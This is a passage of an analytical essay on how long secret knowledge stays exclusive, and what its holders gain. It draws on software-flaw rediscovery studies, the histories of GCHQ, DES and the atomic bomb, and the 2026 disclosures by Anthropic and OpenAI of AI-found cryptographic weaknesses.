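| A capability insight | Helps others find further insights | The holder, perhaps increasingly | Rival developers and other researchers |

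Repairing a flaw does more to end the holder's advantage than announcing it. Miller wrote that a flaw's value can fall from very high to almost zero in an instant, but users who haven't installed the repair remain exposed, and publicity tells more attackers where to look. Some flaws may also have no good repair. If a model revealed a reliable way to mislead judges or voters, publishing it would warn people, but their judgement couldn't be fixed with an update as software can. The holder might lose the advantage of surprise but keep much of the rest. Someone who keeps a software flaw secret may also run the same software, which leaves their own systems open to anyone else who finds the flaw.

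Secrecy is most clearly wasteful when the knowledge is a design. Suppose that every producer can make a product for 10 and one of them finds a secret process that cuts the cost to 8. The holder can charge just under 10 and keep nearly 2 on every unit. Customers get most of the benefit only when others learn the process and competition pushes the price toward 8. A very large cost reduction would help customers sooner, since the holder could make more money by cutting the price and selling more. Arrow made the general point that knowledge does the most good when anyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

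Even a secret design can do some good. A factory that uses a secret process needs fewer resources, and a patient who takes a medicine made by that process still gets better. Hirshleifer concluded that private information that stays private has no social value, but the farmers and traders in his examples profit only from being ahead of the market. A patent is a compromise in which the inventor publishes the design but keeps the sole right to use it for a time.

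Disclosing a forecast can make it worthless to its holder while leaving it very useful to everyone else. If a company knew that a harvest would fail, publishing the forecast would end its chance to buy food cheaply but let other people store food. Disclosing a forecast about people can also make it false. If a company has used its model to predict how a regulator will respond to a merger, it gains by planning around that response, but a regulator that sees the prediction can respond differently. A trader who has acted on a forecast may want to publish it so that prices move. The company has no reason to publish its prediction even after acting on it, because it may want to use the same method again.

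A capability insight can lead to the next one, so keeping it secret also affects later research. Arrow called information the major input to invention apart from the inventor's talent. He argued that a firm is likely to profit from basic research only if it can keep others from using the results, and that keeping them secret makes research in general less efficient. Secrecy therefore gives a developer an advantage over its rivals but slows the field's progress.

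If each capability insight made its holder's research 10% faster and these gains multiplied, a holder with ten insights would work about 2.6 times as fast as a rival with none. If the rival learned five of the ten, the holder would work only about 1.6 times as fast. These numbers are invented, and real insights may overlap or become harder to find. The holder also loses outside help, because others can't correct or build on work they haven't seen, and one of them might have found the next improvement sooner.

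Publishing a capability insight wouldn't give everyone equal power. The insight is non-rival, so every developer could use it, but those with the most chips would still benefit most. A company with a million chips could gain far more power from the same paper than a laboratory with a few hundred.

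## How long does secret knowledge stay secret, and what did earlier holders gain?

A secret process or private forecast gives its holder an advantage only until others have it too. Even if a company keeps a finding completely secret, someone else can discover it independently. If they also keep it secret, the company may not notice that it has lost its advantage.

### How exclusivity ends

Rediscovery occurs when another party independently finds the same thing. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The flaw had been in the code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found it within a few days of each other in 2014.

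Holders of secret knowledge can lose exclusive possession through theft as well as through independent rediscovery. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The next year, attackers used one of the exposed flaws to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world. Herr and colleagues counted five serious flaws in the leak and knew of only one that somebody else had already found. The NSA therefore seems to have lost exclusive possession of the other four through theft before anyone rediscovered them. Herr and colleagues warn against treating one in five as a general rate of rediscovery, since nobody outside the agency knows how typical those flaws were.

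People who leave take what they know with them. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater sailed for America in 1789, having memorised how the best cotton-spinning machines worked. He had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. A modern researcher who changes employers may have signed a confidentiality agreement, but will still remember which approach worked and which ones failed.

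The holder's own behaviour can also give a secret away. When a company repairs its software, for instance, others can learn from the repair where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Sometimes others only need to learn that something can be done, because they then know the search is worth paying for.

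Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a less direct route. It copies general ability more than any particular finding, and it requires access to the stronger model's answers. A developer that follows a study-only strategy is therefore safer from distillation than one that sells access, but outsiders can still train on whatever the developer publishes.

A secret can also lose its value even if no one else learns it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) asked people who write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, how their exploits usually stopped working. The exploit writers said that most stopped because programmers had changed the code, and fewer because another researcher had found the flaw. Capability insights could lose their value in the same way,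 since a trick for training one kind of model is worth little once everyone has switched to another kind.

### A simple model of decay

Suppose that a secret faces a steady yearly rate of rediscovery, *r*, and a steady yearly rate of leaks, *l*, which includes theft, departures and giveaways. The chance that it still holds after *t* years is

exp(−(*r* + *l*)*t*).

The half-life, or the time by which that chance has fallen to 50%, is about 0.69 divided by (*r* + *l*). Because the two rates add, a holder gains little from better security if rediscovery is quick, or from having found something hard to rediscover if its staff are careless.

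Published estimates usually give *p*, the chance that someone else finds the secret within a year. The corresponding annual rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *p*). If nothing leaks, a 5.7% chance per year gives an *r* of 0.059 and a half-life of just under 12 years, while a 20% chance gives an *r* of 0.223 and a half-life of about three years.

Leaks can easily matter more than rediscovery. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away each year, the leak rate *l* is about 0.2, and the 12-year half-life drops to 2.7 years. With 20 people, the half-life would be nearly nine years. These leak figures are invented because good data on leaks are scarce. Rediscovery is easier to study.

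### Two studies of software flaws

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they called BUSBY. They thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. For each year, they calculated the share of the stockpile that other people had found and disclosed, then removed those exploits before calculating the next year's share. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. They also estimated that an exploit and the flaws behind it would stay secret for 6.9 years on average.

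The 5.76% yearly chance of discovery is inconsistent with the average life of 6.9 years. If the discovery rate is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means a rate of 1 ÷ 6.9, or 0.145 per year, which gives a 13.5% chance of discovery each year and a half-life of 4.8 years. That half-life is close to the median survival time of 5.07 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated without assuming a constant rate. Their 5.76% figure implies a half-life of 12 years, which is far too long.

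The mismatch probably comes from how the two numbers were calculated. A few bad years barely change a median. The stockpile also included exploits that no longer worked on current software because of code changes, and others whose status BUSBY was still checking, which lowered the share of known discoveries. The estimate of average life used only 127 exploits, all with known starting dates and all either still secret or known to others. The average life is the better guide to how long a secret will last.

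Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records of a different set of flaws, mostly serious ones in Android, OpenSSL and the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, and counted how many had been reported by more than one party. Overall, 12.7% had, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57, but the project kept poor records, which listed only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

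These figures are revised. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15% to 20% a year, from the original version of July 2017. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The original count for Chrome had included duplicates from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. A yearly chance of 20% is therefore close to the estimate for Android but too high for the whole collection.

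The table shows what each figure would mean if the rate stayed constant and nothing leaked.

| Basis of the estimate | Found by others within a year | Half-life | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile, median year | 5.7% | 11.8 years | 75% | 56% |
| Private stockpile, average life | 13.5% | 4.8 years | 48% | 23% |
| Four open-source projects | 12.7% | 5.1 years | 51% | 26% |
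| Android alone | 21.9% | 2.8 years | 29% | 8% |

On the better reading of the RAND data, the two studies' results are nearly the same over a full year but differ sharply over the first few months. RAND found 0.87% in 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months.

Some of that gap comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public learned of a flaw that a private group already held. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties reported to its developer, even if one of them was the developer itself. About 60% of the flaws in the RAND study were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, while all of Herr and colleagues' were in open-source projects. People looking for flaws to use in spying may also search in different places and use different methods than people looking for flaws to report.

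Neither study measured how often two parties find the same flaw and both keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about rediscovery by foreign agencies that work in secret, but RAND's figures count only flaws that became public.

A constant rate of discovery fits the RAND data fairly well. It predicts that a quarter of the flaws will be known within 2.0 years and three quarters within 9.6 years, and Ablon and Bogart found 1.5 and 9.5 years. It fits the other study badly, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second finder within that month, while a constant rate that reached 21.9% in a year would give only 2%.

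Part of this early rush is an artefact of reporting, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has published a fix, so later rediscoveries go uncounted. But some flaws are also easier to find than others. Suppose half of a stockpile is easy secrets with a yearly rediscovery rate of 1, and the other half is hard ones with a rate of 0.05. After three years, about 95% of the surviving secrets would be hard ones. So a holder whose secret has lasted a few years can reasonably expect it to last longer than the average suggests, provided the people searching for it don't suddenly get better.

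### What changes when models do the searching

Both studies describe human researchers, helped by software such as fuzzers, which feed a program random or malformed input until it crashes. If a model made the discovery, a rival may be able to repeat it by asking a similar model the same question. People had failed for decades to find Claude's algorithm for the 3SUM problem, but a second model of similar ability might have needed only a few months.

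Similar models may also tend to make the same discoveries. Ablon and Bogart noted that researchers who used the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. The leading developers train their models on much of the same text with broadly similar methods, so their models' discoveries could overlap more than those of two human teams.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives one estimate of how soon others will catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on 3 December 2026, prompted by that day's announcements about cryptography. He put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

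Other estimates vary with the period and the skill measured. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. It had estimated three months in October 2025, and in October 2026 it estimated six to seven months for hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably closer to the lag on new problems.

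All of these lags are measured between available models. If a company keeps a model to itself, the total lag also includes the time until anyone else can use an equally good closed model. If the company's model was six months ahead of the best released models, and open-weight models needed another seven months to catch up, the general public would wait 13 months for a comparable tool. Other closed developers may be much closer behind. In 2026, two laboratories separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

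A constant rate describes this situation poorly, because others are unlikely to repeat a discovery that needs a frontier model until they have a good enough model, and from then on many people could. In the 13-month example, suppose that outsiders had a 10% chance of finding the secret each month after the first 13. The chance that it was still secret would then fall quickly, reaching 50% after about 20 months in all.

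A rival with a capable model would still have to pick the right question, as with OpenAI's mathematics results. But once a company announces that a problem has a solution, rivals know where to direct their computing power, even if the company withholds the method.

AI could make leaks more or less likely. If a model did most of the research, only a few people may need to know the result, and the earlier sums show how much that can help keep it secret. But the model's records may contain the whole finding in a form that someone could copy in seconds. A thief who took the model's weights would gain the means to look for more secrets, which is more valuable than any one secret.

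### The argument over distillation

Distillation could shorten the lag. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

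Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

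Moonshot had said that its K3 model's leap in performance came mainly from original changes to the architecture, not from distillation, as 佘 (2026) recalls in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. According to 佘, Chinese developers went two months without a major release after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and some observers took this gap as proof that the Chinese companies had depended on distillation. 佘 called Moonshot's release of the improved K3.1 Pro in October the most direct counterexample.

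The timing is weak evidence either way. Two months is a short gap between major models, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers that someone had collected before the defences improved. An original architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer can train a new kind of model on a rival's outputs. But K3.1 Pro is evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, that Chinese progress would stop as soon as the supply of answers from American models stopped.

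A company could lengthen its lead by restricting access to its models if Chinese developers are catching up mostly through distillation. If they are mostly making their own discoveries, the company would lose customers and gain little time by restricting access.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Older secrets can show what an exclusive lead was worth. One belonged to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key first, and governments worked hard to deliver keys safely. In January 1970, GCHQ's James Ellis argued in an internal paper that sharing a secret key wasn't necessary in principle. The recipient could publish one piece of information for locking messages and keep a second piece private for unlocking them.

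Ellis had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and working those out from a large enough product takes far too long. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found another method, which let two people agree on a secret key over an open line.

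GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, but its exclusive possession had ended two decades earlier, and after that the only secret left was that GCHQ had been first. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a close relative of Cocks's method, now called RSA. Ellis's idea had stayed exclusive for nearly seven years and Cocks's method for about three and a half.

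GCHQ seems to have gained very little in the years when it alone knew about public-key cryptography. The computers of the time were slow, and the agency already had couriers and a working system for distributing keys. Public-key cryptography is most useful when strangers need to communicate securely, as millions of people now do when they shop online. That takes a network in which everybody uses the same published method, which a secret agency could not create by itself. The inventors of RSA patented their version and built a company on it.

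### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

Another secret lasted much longer and was probably worth more to its holders. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government adopted it in 1977, and banks around the world came to use it. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight tables of numbers called S-boxes. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables, and because the NSA had been involved, some critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them.

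Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed the real reason in an account of the design published in 1994. By 1974 the team knew about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the differences pass through the rounds. If some output differences turn up more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. IBM had chosen the S-boxes to make such patterns rare.

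The NSA already knew the method too. According to Coppersmith, IBM agreed after discussions with the agency to keep its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. That would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and presented it publicly in 1990. They found that it could break some ciphers with a few thousand chosen messages or fewer. Their best version needed about 140 trillion to break the full DES, which made it useless in practice. They also found that even small changes to the S-boxes would have made DES much weaker, which implied that its designers had known about the attack.

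The secret lasted about 16 years. At the half-life of 4.8 years implied by RAND's average, only about one secret in ten would last that long. The case is famous partly because the secret lasted, so we can infer little from it about the typical secret. It also lasted longer because very few people outside government studied ciphers seriously in the early 1970s. The rate of rediscovery depends on how many capable people are looking, and that number grew quickly after 1976. Rivals can now add searchers by buying computing power, so a developer can't assume its secret will last just because nobody has found it yet.

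This kind of knowledge was easy for a spy agency to use. The NSA already intercepted foreign messages, so a better way to break ciphers could be valuable at once, and its targets might not notice. How much the agency gained is unknown, because it hasn't published which ciphers it broke this way. The holders also shared some of the benefit without revealing the secret. DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of, although they had to take this on trust, and many didn't.

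The designers of DES were ahead on differential cryptanalysis, but their cipher was still vulnerable to other attacks. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which needed fewer messages to break DES than the differential method did. The cipher's keys were also too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that found one in 56 hours by trying possible keys.

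### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted a little over four years. American officials had expected it to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had suggested it might last as long as 20 years, and in the summer of 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

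The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, which was that an atomic bomb would work. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme within weeks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had also given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. On that estimate, spying shortened the American monopoly by two or three years. Even with the design, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test.

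The bombs helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much they mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war that week. After 1945 the gains are harder to see. The monopoly may have reassured Western Europe and let the United States bring most of its troops home. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it never agreed on terms with the Soviet Union.

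Part of the reason is that the United States had few bombs. It held about 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and crews needed days to assemble each one. Making and delivering bombs required plutonium and aircraft as well as knowledge. The American government was also unwilling to start another war, this time against a recent ally.

Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, argued about whether a more ruthless US government could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. JoshuaFox suggested that the United States might have managed it by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led Stalin to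 overrun the rest of Europe. Larks thought that even with a 50% chance of success, the United States would probably not have risked its own destruction.

Lumifer's objection seems strong for 1945 and 1946, when the stockpile was tiny, and weaker for 1949, when the United States had well over 100 bombs. KatjaGrace argued that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to do the same. The bomb gave more power than GCHQ's mathematics largely because the United States also had factories, an air force and the world's biggest economy.

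### Enough time to use it

How much a holder gains from a secret depends on how long the secret takes to use as well as how long it lasts. Among the exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and 71% took a month or less. A lead of a few months is ample for building an exploit but much too short for developing a new drug like those Anthropic acquired with Mithril. A rival with a similar model would have plenty of time to find the same molecule, so the holder would need a patent to protect it.

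Capability insights fall somewhere in between. A change that speeds up a developer's experiments might bring benefits within weeks. One that requires training a new frontier model could take months, and one that requires new chips or data centres could take years. If the best open-weight models stay three to ten months behind, a developer could use the fastest of these insights several times before the public had a comparable model. The slowest might become common knowledge before the developer had the chips or data centres needed to use them.

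## What happened in 2026 when two laboratories found weaknesses in widely used cryptography?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used their models to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic published its first findings, which affected nothing in use. When both companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government and withheld the details from the public. This is the clearest known case of a few organisations holding an important insight from unreleased models.

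### The attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July Anthropic published two results that its researchers had obtained with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the general public. One was an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or message is genuine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a future standard, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack, which halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. Breaking a small version should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the attack reduced this to about 2³⁸, 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

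The other result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type. The version that Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers routinely test its strength by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The model sped up the best attack of one kind on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody could carry out the faster attack in practice, though, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

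Each result cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. A small company could have raised the money and hired a similar researcher, so it mainly lacked access to the model.

The model worked on the AES problem for about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that its result was right. A company can't rely on a secret result like this until it has checked it, and rivals can catch up in the meantime. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

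Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and sent advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. It ended its post by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. Anthropic thought academia, government and industry would all have to help answer that question.

### Post-quantum cryptography and the lattice results

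Quantum computers calculate using the physics of very small particles. A big enough one could quickly solve some of the problems that protect widely used encryption, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, but nobody has built one that big. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable methods with others that researchers expect to withstand quantum computers too. It runs on ordinary computers, so organisations can adopt it now.

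*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) set out NIST's plan for the change. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the plan also included federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, before the 2035 cutoff.

Two of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published new lattice results that it had obtained with unreleased Claude models (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Two weeks earlier, it had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers.

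CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, explains that the main result was a new quantum attack. Using it against the two standards would take vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were already far from practical. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a 302-digit number. The attack matters more for theory, because it implies that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add less security than researchers had believed. Other results in the release strengthened the case for a different family of lattice methods.

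The panel expected the attack to improve. It still recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources.

CIRG also asked AI companies to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Knowledge of failed attacks can be exclusive too. A laboratory that has spent months attacking a dozen ciphers knows which ones held up and can choose its own protection accordingly, while everyone else learns only about the weaknesses it announces.

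### The first week of December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It revealed that AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight companies that backed the government's call for faster upgrades: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

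The agencies had not said who made the discoveries, and many people wondered whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice results. On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists that they did not. He said the discovery was new and valid, and concerned other algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times linked the discovery to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

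On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Programmers can fix most software flaws by correcting a mistake, but here users have to replace the method itself, which can take years. The companies added that the findings didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public.

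The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They gave two reasons for doing this research. Testing shows them what a model can do before they release it, and finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They presumably withheld the methods to give defenders more time, since a description would help attackers.

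As in July, the knowledge came from running models. Neither company credited it to reading a model's internals, and neither had to release the model to obtain it, so the loose version of a study-only strategy could also have produced the same knowledge.

The public record shows who had the information only in outline.

| Party | What it is known to have had | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods | "In recent months", exact dates withheld |
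| US government | The companies' reports of the weaknesses | Before 2 December; the companies say they reported promptly |
| Britain's NCSC | Confirmation that the discovery was new and valid | By 3 December |
| Cloudflare | A briefing on something its chief executive called "a big deal" | By 3 December |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Not public, though all five backed the call for upgrades | By 2 December at the latest, if they had a briefing |
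| Everyone else | The existence of the weaknesses, then the names of the discoverers | 2 December, then 3 to 5 December |

Other people may know the details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that those who had learned them were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Academic cryptographers, who would normally explain such a finding to the public, had mostly stayed silent.

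### Urgent, but no immediate threat

Officials had to persuade some network operators to upgrade quickly without alarming everyone else. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports two American messages from 2 December. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA wanted operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. The NSA's own release also called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat to sensitive information.

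The British messages were no easier to follow. Around midday on 2 December, Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported the NCSC's advice to keep to existing timetables after the lattice results. After the American warning, the NCSC published a notice advising "urgent action", but it kept its timetable, which called for organisations to upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse explained that some people had treated the deadlines as optional and should stop doing so. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was serious but neither imminent nor pervasive.

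These positions can be consistent, because people can record encrypted data now and read it later. The NSA warned that adversaries were already recording it. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and its computers will take four years to upgrade. A record sent just before the upgrade finishes must still be safe 24 years from now, so the hospital should start work even if no attack will be practical for a decade. But this argument was just as good in November, before the warning, so the new discoveries must have made officials less confident about how long the old methods would last.

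On 27 October, NIST published the plan with 2035 as the final date. By Soghoian's account, it promised a faster timetable on 3 December, only about five weeks later. It also said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thought NIST was referring to the published lattice work, which would leave the secret findings unaddressed.

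People had little information, so they speculated. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote "Do not ignore this" on social media. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Soghoian worried that a panicked upgrade could take important systems down.

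Such fears were likely to affect cryptocurrencies, which rely on cryptography to protect coins from theft. Bitcoin was trading at about $60,600 on 1 December, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026), and Bloomingbit later reported that the price had fallen sharply. The warnings may not explain the whole fall, because a sentiment index on Basis Desk's page already showed "extreme fear" before the NSA's warning. On 3 December, hours after the US warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years each moved 50 coins, worth about $3 million at the 1 December price, to more secure types of address. The timing suggests that the owners, or one owner with four wallets, were reacting to the news rather than using inside knowledge, which would have been more useful before the warning.

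### How exclusive was the knowledge?

Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which makes it less likely that any laboratory could be the only holder of such knowledge. How much less likely depends on whether they found the same weaknesses, which they haven't said. Johnson wrote that both had independently discovered "the flaws", and Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery. Both descriptions suggest the weaknesses were the same, but the joint statement is consistent with either possibility.

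If the weaknesses were the same, neither laboratory had them to itself for more than a few months. That is much shorter than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography or the half-life of the software flaws in RAND's study, though one case isn't enough to establish a new rate. The public heard about a case in which both laboratories succeeded, but a finding made by only one laboratory might still be secret.

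If the weaknesses were different, each company may have had something exclusive until it reported to the government, but there would probably be more to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by making two catches, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. Suppose each company found three weaknesses. If all three matched, the estimated total is 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or three, and none remain to be found. If only one matched, the estimate is 3 × 3 ÷ 1, or nine, of which the companies would have found five between them. This method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. But both companies would tend to find the easy ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

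The lattice results are another hint that different laboratories' discoveries converge, since researchers using discoveries from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same area of mathematics by different routes. CIRG mentions that other recent attacks on the same broad family of methods, separate from Anthropic's, drew on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

Only a small group has known the details since the companies reported their findings, but each briefing has added people who could leak them. Some information got out almost at once. The Financial Times had the discoverers' names two days before they confirmed them. Outside experts also studied the NSA's technical guidance for clues about which cryptographic methods had become weaker, since advice on what to replace first can reveal where the problem lies. The most dangerous information, how to carry out an attack, had not become public by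 8 December.

Anthropic and OpenAI didn't expect to stay ahead for long. They wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs" and planned to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027. Others might catch up around then if the best open-weight models stay three to ten months behind and unreleased models are not far ahead of released ones. The companies haven't said that they chose the date for this reason.

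### A head start on repairs

The two companies had previously expected their own upgrades to take several more years. Most other organisations still have later targets. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a federal deadline of 2030, which an executive order had brought forward from 2035, and a target of 2029 at Google. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the American and British goal as the start of 2031. The two companies plan to be safe about three and a half years before that date.

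Knowing exactly what is weak should also speed up the work. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems to upgrade and only 100 use an affected method. If it knows which 100, it can remove the new danger after a tenth of the work. An organisation that doesn't know might leave some of those systems until last. The NSA's guidance helps by telling operators to list their algorithms and deal with equipment they can't update, but it can't include the full reasoning behind its priorities.

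The companies' early date doesn't prove that they used this advantage, because they also have plenty of money and engineers, and newer systems than a typical hospital or power station. They also shared some of the benefit by reporting to the government and publicly backing faster upgrades. Ordinary people may already have much of the protection without doing anything. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption covered about 70% of British internet traffic, and that reputable services and automatic updates would bring it to more people.

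### What a less cautious holder might have done

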